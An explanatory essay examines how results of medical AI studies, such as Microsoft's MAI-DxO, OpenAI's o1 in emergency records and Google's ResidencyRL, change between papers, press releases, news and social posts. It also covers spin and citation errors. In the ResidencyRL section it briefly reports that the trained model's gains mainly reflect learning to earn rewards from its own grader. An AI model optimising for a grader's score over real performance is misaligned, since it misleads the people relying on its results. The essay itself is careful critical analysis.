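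The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objects that these doctors were generalists with no search engine, textbook, colleague or specialist to consult. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, and nobody would expect a diagnosis within 12 minutes.

Nori and colleagues banned aids because the case reports are online, so a doctor with a search engine could have found the published answer, and because search engines now display AI-written summaries that might have given hints. They chose generalists because the cases cover so many diseases. They also ask whether an AI should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team, but don't settle the question. King and Nori defend the ban as a "fair comparison to raw human performance".

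Comparing performance from memory is reasonable, but it suits a language model, which has absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training. Readers can't tell from the phrase "experienced physicians" that the doctors relied on memory alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes this clear with one word, giving the doctors' 20% as the score of "unaided physicians".

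The case reports might also have been in the models' training data, which would have let the models memorize the answers. To check this, the researchers held out the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the rest. The doctors worked only on these 56 cases, whereas the 85.5% covers all 304, but this doesn't explain the gap either, because the AI systems tended to score higher on the 56. The automated grading doesn't explain it either. Company doctors regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from the human participants. They disagreed with five of the automated grades and thought four of those were too strict.

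"MAI-DxO" covers several configurations. The one that scored 85.5% runs several virtual panels on each case and merges their conclusions. Its visits and tests cost an estimated $7,184 per case, compared with an average of $2,963 for the doctors. A cheaper configuration scored 79.9% at about $2,400. King and Nori write that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and less expensive than the doctors. That is true of the cheaper configuration, but the one that scored 85.5% was more expensive than the doctors.

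The average also doesn't show how much the doctors differed. The most accurate of the 21 scored 41%, and the system's best score is 2.1 times that.

### MAI-DxO against doctors with references

*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026, with the system now running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers reported results for doctors with and without access to reference materials, and added 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records. These two comparisons address part of the objection. ummid News Network's *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main scores from the paper's abstract and adds the figure for doctors without references.

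| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, journal cases, generalists without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 |
| 2026 paper, journal cases, generalists without references | 83.2% | about 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026 paper, journal cases, generalists with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47 |
| 2026 paper, emergency cases, generalists | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 34 |

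News outlets used different rows of this table. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, described the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians using textbooks and the internet, which matches the ratio of 2.3. A day later, ummid ran a headline with "up to 4 times more accurate than doctors". Its article lists 83%, 36% and 22%, and only 83 and 22 give a ratio close to four, so the headline depends on using the doctors who had no references and rounding 3.8 up.

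In South Korea, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reported a ratio of up to 3.7, also based on the doctors without references. A subheading applies the 3.7 to both rare diseases and emergencies, but the article gives 1.7 for the emergency cases.

These ratios depend heavily on how hard the cases are. An AI can be four times as accurate as doctors only if the doctors score 25% or less. If the doctors were right 90% of the time, as they might be on everyday complaints, even a perfect system would be only 1.1 times as accurate. Comparing error rates gives a different impression. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 1.7 times as often as the doctors, but the doctors were wrong 2.7 times as often as MAI-DxO. Quoting both scores avoids the problem.

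The new results also show how much the ban on references mattered. With references, the doctors scored about 14 points higher on the journal cases, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap and leaves 47 points. The ban was a real flaw in the 2025 comparison, but its effect was too small to justify dismissing the result.

Even with references, however, a generalist lacks a specialist's expertise. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the 83% and 36% figures but warns that the test was a simulation and that the doctors "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases". 박 relays the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch. A hospital team of specialists would probably do better than 36%, but how much better is unknown.

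MAI-DxO can also be compared with the language model without the virtual panel. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases, so the panel added 4.3 percentage points. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

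The panel made a larger difference to cost, cutting it from an estimated $8,409 per case to $5,430. That was still more than the $4,725 for doctors with references, though a configuration with a budget scored 80.9% at $2,241. Most of the lead over doctors therefore comes from a general-purpose model, and Microsoft's own contribution is mainly the lower cost.

### OpenAI's o1 against two internists

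The emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) in internal medicine. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and the two doctors each used the same records to list up to five diagnoses.

Two other internists had established each patient's final diagnosis from the complete record, including later visits, and they graded the lists. When asked whether each list came from a human or an AI, they chose "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked. The preprint reports the percentage of the 79 cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The counts in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

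| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse on arrival | 65.8% (52) | 54.4% (43) | 48.1% (38) |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% (55) | 60.8% (48) | 50.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% (63) | 75.9% (60) | 68.4% (54) |

The model was ahead at every stage, but its lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients at triage to three at admission. The two doctors differed from each other by five, eight and six patients at the three stages. At the two later stages, that difference was larger than o1's lead over the better doctor, so a different pair of internists could have changed the result noticeably.

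The totals alone are not enough to calculate a confidence interval for o1's lead. Because o1 and the doctors read the same records, the calculation requires the number of patients only o1 diagnosed correctly and the number only the doctors did.

The results in the *Science* version, from April 2026, are similar. o1 scored 67% at patient arrival, and *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives about 50% to 55% for the doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 55% "for physicians", but that is only the better doctor's score, so the AI's lead looks slightly smaller than it would against the average of the two.

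For admission, AI Business Radar's *AI Scored 89% on ER Treatment Plans* (2026) gives 82% for o1 and 70% to 79% for the doctors. Out of 76 patients, that is 62 for o1 and 60 for the better doctor. AI Business Radar is a news digest whose headline misdescribes another of the study's results, so it is best to check its numbers in the paper before quoting them.

The word "superhuman", which the journal version dropped from its title, was too strong for the emergency results. A superhuman system would outperform any human, but this one outperformed two physicians, by a few patients in the final stage. The preprint's abstract also mentions "a baseline of hundreds of physicians", but that baseline comes from the experiments with written cases, and most of its scores came from earlier studies. A summary that combines "hundreds of physicians" with "real emergency patients" merges separate experiments.

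The task also differed from ordinary diagnosis because o1 and the two doctors gave second opinions. By the second stage, the records included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and by the third they included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. Some of the improvement from 65.8% to 79.7% may therefore come from the treating doctors' work. The researchers did not score those doctors, so the study can't show whether o1 would have done better than they did.

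### The correction about "ER doctors"

NPR, the American public radio network, first published its story on the study with a headline claiming that AI had outperformed ER doctors. On 1 May 2026, the day after the paper came out, NPR corrected the headline and explained that the study had compared AI with internal medicine doctors. WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the copy on a member station's website, has the new headline and the correction at the bottom, but the caption of the photograph at the top still describes the doctors the AI outperformed as "ER doctors".

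Fortune (2026) had the comparator right, describing the two as internal medicine attending physicians.

The difference between the specialties matters because an emergency doctor's job is to decide who needs help first, stabilise patients and choose whether to admit or discharge them, often without knowing the final diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept.

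Still, internists were not a weak comparison group. All the patients in the study went on to a general medical ward or medical intensive care, where much of an internist's work is finding the underlying disease. Emergency doctors might have scored lower on the same lists, or higher at triage, where they have more practice working with little information. The corrected claim is therefore about different doctors, but it is no less impressive than the original.

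### Rubric scores and correct diagnoses

A percentage in such a study may be a median score rather than the share of diagnoses that were correct. In another experiment in the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview six written cases that had never been public, and its median score was 97%. In an earlier study, doctors using conventional resources such as internet searches had a median score of 74% on the same cases.

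The AI's 97% cannot be the share of diagnoses it got right, though a reader could easily take it and the doctors' 74% that way. The AI answered each of the six cases once, so its share of correct diagnoses could have been 83% (five of six) or 100%, but nothing in between.

The 97% and 74% are shares of the points on a rubric for written answers. Graders gave points for the initial diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, while three good next steps were worth six. A doctor who named the right disease every time but wrote down little of the reasoning would get a low score. Language models readily write the thorough answers that earn points on this rubric, but busy doctors often don't.

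The lead is also less certain than the two medians suggest. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases and between people, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the AI was 20.2 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases are too few to settle whether the AI did better. The interval includes zero, so the data are only just compatible with no difference, and about as compatible with a lead of 40 points.

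The preprint's results section states that o1-preview "performed comparably" to the doctors on these cases, which matches the interval. The discussion section's claim of "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment" conflicts with that statement and does not match the interval.

In a different experiment, with five cases about managing a patient's care, the AI's median was 86% of the rubric points, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources. The modelled difference was 49.0 points (31.7 to 66.3). This seems to be the source of the AI Business Radar headline that an AI scored 89% on "ER treatment plans" and "two expert doctors" scored 34%. The 89% may be a revised figure from the journal version. But the 34% matches the median of 199 responses from doctors in an earlier study to questions about written cases. The headline wrongly attributes that score to the two internists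 from the emergency-room experiment.

Other scores in the preprint are even further from diagnostic accuracy. One rated how well answers documented clinical reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each in four parts. On this measure, o1-preview earned a perfect mark for 78 of its 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors in how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared in the first list.

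An AI can also be compared with doctors who use it. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors who could use GPT-4 had 76% and doctors without it had 74%. So even when an AI outscores doctors, a doctor using it may not match its score.

### How good the models are at diagnosis

Even with these qualifications, the two studies support the conclusion that the best language models, given a written account of an ill patient, name the right diagnosis more often than a generalist doctor working alone. On hard published cases, neither the doctors' lack of textbooks nor an unlucky choice of doctors can explain so large a lead. On real emergency patients' records, o1, a model from December 2024, did better than two experienced internists at every stage, most clearly when there was least information. The studies used different cases, doctors and grading methods,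 which makes a shared flaw less likely, although Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of both preprints.

David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, was not involved in the o1 study. He told NPR that the technology was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", and that the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

False alarms are the largest gap in the evidence. Every patient in the journal cases had a disease to find, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases in both studies came from patients admitted to hospital, so they exclude the many people whom emergency departments examine and send home.

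Microsoft's next test will include patients who have not yet been through that selection. People in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied the records for the o1 study, will answer MAI-DxO's questions directly. According to DoNews, researchers will compare the system's performance with doctors' independent assessments. As of late October 2026, the partners had not published any results.

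## How figures change between study and headline

A result usually reaches the public through a series of texts: the results table, the paper's abstract, a press release, news stories and social media posts. Each writer has less room than the one before and often works from the previous text instead of the paper. The number itself usually survives. The words that give it meaning often don't, and four kinds of change can turn a correct number into a false or misleading claim:

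- Wrong measure: a writer attaches the number to a different quantity, for example by calling an AUC "accuracy".
- Missing condition: a writer leaves out something the result depends on, such as the ban on reference materials behind MAI-DxO's fourfold lead over doctors.
- Wider population: a result for one group becomes a result for a larger one, so that two internists become "doctors", or mice become people.
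- Stronger verb: "matched" becomes "beat", or "may cause" becomes "causes".

### From the results table to the abstract

Figures can start to change within the paper itself. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a language model through practice consultations. The team, mostly from Google, had Gemini 3.5 Flash interview patients played by a language model and rewarded Flash based on grades from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the trained model with the original on 200 ordinary cases and 200 adversarial ones, in which the simulated patient might play down symptoms, hide facts or try to manipulate the AI.

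| Share of cases | Original model | Trained model | Wording in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good list of diagnoses, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% | none |
| Good list of diagnoses, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% | "improves diagnostic accuracy by 7.0%" |
| Missed a warning sign, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% | "reduces missed red flag rates by 31%" |
| Took a medically unsafe action, adversarial cases | 21.5% | 16.5% | none |
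| Judged the case less urgent than it was, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% | none |

The 7.0% and the 31% appear in the same sentence of the abstract but are calculated differently. The 7.0% is the difference between 81% and 88% in percentage points. The 31% is a relative reduction, calculated by dividing a fall of 14 percentage points by the original 45.5%. Someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that the trained model still missed a warning sign in 31.5% of the adversarial cases.

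"Diagnostic accuracy" also needs defining, because here it means the share of cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the list of diagnoses at least 4 points out of 5, using the same grading scheme that had supplied the rewards in training. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that these results mainly show that the trained model learned to earn its rewards, and they treat tests from outside the training setup as their main evidence. On one of those tests, built from real hospital records, the trained model diagnosed 60.0% of cases correctly and the original model 53.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

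According to the abstract, the trained model also outperforms the original on all six parts of a test involving repeated visits. That is true of the averages, but the score for diagnosis and management rose only from 90.4% to 90.7%, which could easily be chance. The abstract does include both the 88% and the 81%, and it ends with a warning that the system still needs testing in real clinical work.

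Researchers use the term "spin" for wording that makes findings look stronger than the data support. *Spin and Methodological Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* uses an established classification with three categories: misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. A wrong measure or a missing condition would usually belong in the first category, a stronger verb in the second and a wider population in the third.

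In the conference abstract *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan looked for spin in 423 medical AI studies published in 2023. They defined spin as distortion that makes an AI tool's performance seem more beneficial than it is, and coded two forms of it, overemphasizing the results and exaggerating how applicable a model is in the clinic. In 56% of the studies, the conclusions in the abstract focused selectively on significant results. In 71%, the body of the paper contained strong statements such as "clearly shows". In 24%, the researchers made recommendations for clinical practice without externally validating the model in the same study.

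The 24% is probably the most useful of these figures, because a coder can check for external validation without much judgment, although some teams may have validated their models in a separate paper. The 71% is harder to interpret, because "clearly shows" is spin only if the data don't clearly show the result, and Yuan and Tan do not report how often that was the case. In 48% of abstracts, they also found qualifiers that, in their view, subtly suggested stronger findings than were warranted. They gave "very" and "might" as examples, but "might" normally weakens a claim.

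One reviewer collected the data, and a second repeated the work only for uncertain cases. If the main reviewer was consistently strict or lenient, every percentage would shift. Sampling error matters less, since 56% of 423 studies has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 61%. The study is evidence that promotional wording is common in medical AI papers, but not that half of them misreport their results.

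Spin is common in other fields too. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts. A language model did the coding, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91% on a set of abstracts with known answers. If those rates held for all 663, the true share was nearer 39%, because some of the flagged abstracts were false positives. *Spin in dental publications*, a review of 13 studies, found estimates from 30% to 86%. Because estimates vary this widely, it is unsafe to compare rates between fields unless the same coders applied the same rules to both.

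### Press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration in health news begins. The study compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if the statement went beyond the paper. For example, if a paper reported that people who drink more wine have more cancer, a release stating that wine causes cancer would count.

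By this standard, 40% of the releases gave exaggerated advice, 33% made exaggerated claims about causes, and 36% exaggerated what research on animals, cells or simulations meant for people. Each percentage is out of only the releases to which that question applied. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release did.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. This time two researchers coded every text.

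| Share of news stories that exaggerated | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Claims about causes | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Non-human research applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern held for causal claims and for non-human research but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a reminder not to eat too much of it, the coders would have had to count the reminder as exaggeration because it was not in the paper.

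Neither study found that exaggerated releases attracted significantly more coverage. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the question remains open.

These comparisons can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the releases, because a striking result might tempt the press officer and the journalist separately. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested the link in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. They randomly assigned each release to receive suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence (such as "may" for a correlation), a suggested sentence on whether the study could establish a cause, both suggestions, or, in the control group, only an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could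 refuse the changes.

News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims and in 52% when they had not. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect may be small because many control releases were already carefully worded and press offices rejected some of the suggested changes. Grouping the releases by their final wording gives a much larger difference in headlines, 60% against 32%, but that comparison is no longer randomised, so other differences between the releases could explain it. The share of releases that made the news was 55% with or without the intervention, so there was no sign that careful wording reduced coverage.

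Press releases may also have improved since 2011. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that causal overstatements in them became less common after the first study.

All of this research concerns health news in general. It measures shifts to stronger verbs and wider populations, but doesn't estimate how often press officers confuse an AUC with accuracy or omit the comparator. It is still a good reason to check the press release when a news story about medical AI seems exaggerated.

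### News stories

*End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019) reported that a Google system achieved a "94.4% area under the curve" on 6,716 cases from an American screening trial. Writing an AUC as a percentage is legitimate, but it makes the number look like a share of patients, and news reports can then present it as the wrong measure. The system is now old, and its results don't show how well current AI performs.

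Google's announcement, *A promising step forward for predicting lung cancer*, kept the term AUC and briefly explained it. But on the day the paper came out, the biotechnology news site GEN reported that the model "predicted nodules with an accuracy of 94%". This gives the wrong measure and also the wrong target, because the system predicted cancer and many nodules are harmless.

Figures in GEN's own story suggest that being "94% accurate" would not be impressive. The researchers trained the system on 42,290 scans, which included only about 500 cases of cancer. If cancer was similarly rare in the test cases, calling every scan healthy would have been about 99% accurate.

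The same GEN story correctly reported that the system made fewer errors than all six radiologists when neither the system nor the radiologists had the patient's earlier scans, and did about as well as the radiologists when both had them. Google's announcement mentioned only the first result.

Google also changed a measure, in a way that made its result look weaker. Ardila and colleagues reported an absolute reduction of 11% in false positives, which means 11 percentage points. In its announcement, Google described this as a reduction of false-positive exams "by more than 11 percent", which reads as a relative reduction. If the radiologists had wrongly flagged 30 of every 100 healthy people, an absolute reduction of 11 points would leave 19, but a relative reduction of 11% would leave about 27. The difference matters to patients because false positives in the screening trial that supplied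 Google's data had led to invasive procedures and several deaths, according to a story carried by the broadcaster KQED.

Medical Xpress' headline *Artificial intelligence system spots lung cancer before radiologists* (2019) is stronger than the article's text, whose first sentence describes performance "meeting or exceeding that of expert radiologists". "Before" implies that the system found cancers earlier, but the comparison with the six radiologists concerned errors. One possible reason for such mismatches is that headlines and stories usually have different writers, as Adams and colleagues point out, and the headline writer is a step further from the source.

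A brief item from HealthDay (2019), published eight days after the paper, kept "area under the curve", so lack of space does not explain GEN's mistake. One story is not enough to show how common the mistake was.

No content analysis from 2024 to 2026 seems to have measured how often news stories distort medical AI figures. The closest studies measure tone. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* covers 71 articles from September 2025 to January 2026, and its coders classed 29 of the headlines as alarmist. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* examined 40 articles on AI in general from four European countries and found 28 of them positive or mainly positive. An earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence in healthcare from the perspective of digital media*, found 17 articles from early 2023 that discussed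 the effects of ChatGPT in health care, 15 of them favourable but prudent.

Tone seems to depend on the subject, with alarm in stories about harm and optimism in stories about new technology. An article's figures can be right or wrong whatever its tone, so these studies don't show which direction the errors usually take.

### Social media

In August 2026 a post on X declared doctors "officially cooked" (finished). It cited a Google paper about an "AI doctor" and listed three figures: 88% diagnostic accuracy, 31% fewer missed red flags, and expert clinicians choosing the AI in 87.6% of blind comparisons of consultations. The post had more than 31,000 views within 48 hours. Black Dot Research's *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026), a fact-check for readers in Singapore, identified the paper as *ResidencyRL*.

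All three numbers match the paper's abstract. Black Dot Research still rated the claim that doctors were "cooked" as false, because the researchers had tested the system only in simulation and had written that it still needed validation in clinical work. The post left that out. Its author also called the system the "AlphaGo for medicine", after the Google DeepMind program that beat a human world champion at the board game Go in 2016, but the trained model in *ResidencyRL* had competed only with its own earlier version.

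The 87.6% comes from clinicians who read pairs of consultations, one by the trained model and one by the original, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 85 of 97 cases and the original in 10, and rated 2 as ties. No doctors treated the simulated patients for comparison, but without the words "over the original model", the figure sounds like a preference for AI over doctors. The 88% can't be compared with doctors' performance either, because nobody knows what a doctor would have scored on those cases.

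The abstract contains the comparison, but a reader has to look for it. Liévin and colleagues write that clinicians preferred "the trained agent", and they mention the original model in the next sentence, which is about a different test. Someone writing a short post could easily have left out the comparator without intending to mislead anyone.

Liévin and colleagues do cite earlier studies that compare AI with doctors. In those studies, AMIE, another Google system, matched primary care doctors in consultations with people playing patients. A post about AI and doctors could have cited them, though matching doctors in a simulation would still not make doctors obsolete.

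### Which simplifications leave a claim true

Journalists can reasonably argue that they have to simplify, since a news story with every threshold and confidence interval would have few readers. Sumner and colleagues accept that news has a different purpose from a journal article and need not word claims the same way. Bratton and colleagues add that a change of audience can justify a change of wording.

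Many simplifications do no harm. A writer can round 94.4% to 94%, call low-dose computed tomography a "CT scan", or replace a sensitivity of 80% with "found 48 of 60 cancers". Some changes of wording are also harmless. Adams and colleagues treated "may cause", "linked to" and "associated with" as equivalent, because earlier research had found that readers do not consistently distinguish between such phrases. Replacing any of these with "causes", however, changes what readers understand.

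A shorter version of a result stays true if it covers only what the researchers measured. The lung cancer and *ResidencyRL* results show that this takes few words.

| Change to avoid | Short and true | Short but false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | "Given one scan with cancer and one without, the AI scored the cancer higher 94% of the time" | "The AI is 94% accurate" |
| Missing condition | "Doctors preferred the new version of the AI to the old one in 88% of test cases" | "Doctors preferred the AI in 88% of cases" |
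| Wider population | "The AI missed fewer warning signs in simulated patients" | "The AI misses fewer warning signs in patients" |
| Stronger verb | "The AI matched or beat six radiologists" | "The AI spots cancer before radiologists" |

A writer can usually leave out the confidence interval when the sample is large and the difference is clear. With a sample as small as 97 comparisons or six radiologists, the writer should at least give that number, which takes one or two words.

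This would fit in a headline. "AI matches or beats six radiologists at reading lung scans" is ten characters shorter than the one Medical Xpress used.

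## How unchecked figures are repeated in papers and by chatbots

Readers who find a referenced figure in a scientific paper usually assume that the reference leads to the original measurement. It may instead lead to a second paper that took the figure from a third. Each new paper adds a reference, so the figure looks better supported even though nobody has measured anything again. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

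### Quotation errors in medical papers

A "quotation" here is any claim that a writer credits to a source, with or without quotation marks, and a quotation error is one that the source does not support. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked a total of 32,074 quotations against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

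Serious errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all, account for 8.0% of all quotations. One early study found confident statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, that cited papers that never mentioned the disorder. Another 7.8% of quotations contain minor errors, such as a paper's reference to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

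Many of the 46 studies also counted secondary quotations as errors. These cite a review or other retelling instead of the original research. The claim may be right, but the reader still has to find the original measurement.

Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over time in the accuracy of quotations published between 1984 and 2022. Their estimate of the error rate is lower than their previous one, which readers could easily mistake for an improvement. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. The estimates differ mainly because many studies had divided the errors by the number of references rather than the number of quotations, and papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. When the researchers estimated the missing numbers of quotations and recalculated the same 28 studies, the rate was 17.0%.

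The new figure comes from a meta-analysis that covers only medicine, but it has already been applied more broadly. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said in a speech that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. *The handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought* (Schneider, 2025) repeats the remark with a link to the meta-analysis.

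Even within medicine, the 17% error rate is an average of studies with very different results. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. More frequently cited journals had only slightly fewer errors, so a journal's prestige does little to predict its error rate.

### Citation chains

Steven Greenberg's classic 2009 study in the *BMJ* described three ways that citation can give a claim more authority than the evidence supports. Authors cite papers that support the claim and neglect those that weaken it. Papers with no data of their own repeat the claim, which adds citations but no evidence. Authors also cite a hypothesis with less and less caution over time, until they state it as fact.

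*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis, in which researchers mapped the citations in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation was effective received only two citations. A long list of references in the operation's favour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this pattern does not prove that the operation fails.

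Some citation chains do not lead to a measurement. Researchers who mapped the references for claims about how many physicians die by suicide could not identify any primary source. According to a reviewer's summary in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”*, every chain ended in a paper that made the claim without a reference, did not appear to make it, or was inaccessible.

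Small error rates compound as a figure is repeated. In a simple model where each retelling is independent and accurate with probability p, the chance that a figure is still correct after n retellings is pⁿ. With an error rate of 17%, p is 0.83, so the chance is 57% after three retellings and 39% after five. If only serious errors count, p is 0.92 and the chance after three retellings is 78%.

The retellings are probably not independent, so 57% could be too low or too high. It is too low if some figures are easier to copy than others, because a figure that has been copied correctly once is then more likely to be an easy one. Suppose half of all figures have a 96% chance of being copied correctly in each retelling and the other half have a 70% chance. The average is still 83%, but 61% of figures are still correct after three retellings. The model also leaves out the possibility that a writer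 goes back to the original and corrects an earlier mistake.

The 57% is too high if each faithful retelling is shorter than the one before, because the next writer then has less context and is more likely to misread the figure. If the chance of a faithful retelling fell from 83% to 75% and then to 67%, only 42% of figures would be repeated faithfully all three times.

The result depends even more on the assumed error rate than on the assumption that errors are independent. An error rate of 5% per retelling would leave 86% of figures intact after three retellings, and a rate of 46% would leave 16%. Baethge and Jergas studied claims of every kind, so nobody knows whether accuracy figures have the same error rate.

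### The claim that radiologists miss 30% of abnormalities

People who compare AI with doctors often say that radiologists miss about 30% of abnormalities. The figure is usually credited to L. Henry Garland, a Californian radiologist who wrote about diagnostic errors in the 1940s and 1950s, but later papers disagree about what he found.

Four sources give a figure of about 30% for radiologists' errors or disagreements, but they define it differently. Shore (2007), in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, gives 30% as the rate at which experienced radiologists disagreed about tuberculosis of the lungs. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives 30% as the discrepancy between readers in a 1959 study of 5,000 chest X-rays. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* gives it as an average error rate on test images with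 proven disease, first estimated in the 1960s. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives 33%, but only for films that contain an abnormality.

A 30% disagreement rate between two radiologists doesn't mean that each of them misses 30% of abnormal films. If each missed 30%, independently of the other, they would disagree on 42% of those films.

The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1959) illustrates this with an example of 100 films, 10 abnormal and 90 normal. A radiologist misses three of the abnormal films and wrongly flags two of the normal ones.

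| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all films | (3 + 2) / 100 | 5% |
| Misses among abnormal films | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Specificity | 88 / 90 | 98% |
| Accuracy | 95 / 100 | 95% |

The same radiologist can be described as missing 30% of abnormalities or as being right 95% of the time. Shore explains the two denominators but confuses the numerators by adding false alarms to misses in both calculations. In Garland's example, that would give an error rate of 50% among the abnormal films.

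Studies of everyday work, where most films are normal, produce much lower error rates. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites 3% to 5% for daily practice and an average of 30% for retrospective studies, both taken from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. The lower figure may be too low, because researchers usually decide what counts as an error by asking other radiologists, so an abnormality that everyone overlooks is never counted.

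Both Brady and *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* also mention 40 million radiology errors a year worldwide. This figure was calculated rather than counted, by taking 4% of an estimated one billion examinations and assuming that a few studies of error rates represent the whole world.

The measurements behind Garland's work date from before 1959. *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) summarises the work of a board of three chest specialists and two radiologists, formed in 1944 to compare types of chest X-ray. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) gives detailed counts from what appears to be the same investigation. Everyone at an institution for American veterans had four kinds of X-ray, and five experts independently checked each one for signs of tuberculosis, giving 20 readings per person. Of 1,256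 films of the standard type, one expert found signs of tuberculosis in 50 and another in 100.

Nobody knew for certain who had tuberculosis, so Yerushalmy, a statistician, used the experts' combined readings as the reference standard. A person counted as positive if at least 11 of the 20 readings were positive. The paper also gives counts for a looser rule that required six. The miss rates below are calculated from the paper's counts for the standard film.

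| Positive readings required | People counted as positive | Readings of their standard films | Readings that missed the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 62 | 310 | 60 (19%) |
| 6 of 20 | 91 | 455 | 158 (35%) |

The same experts reading the same films missed 19% or 35% of positive cases, depending on the rule used. Yerushalmy's figure closest to 30% is 27.6%, which is the average chance of missing the signs in the 41 positive people whose films were not obvious to everyone.

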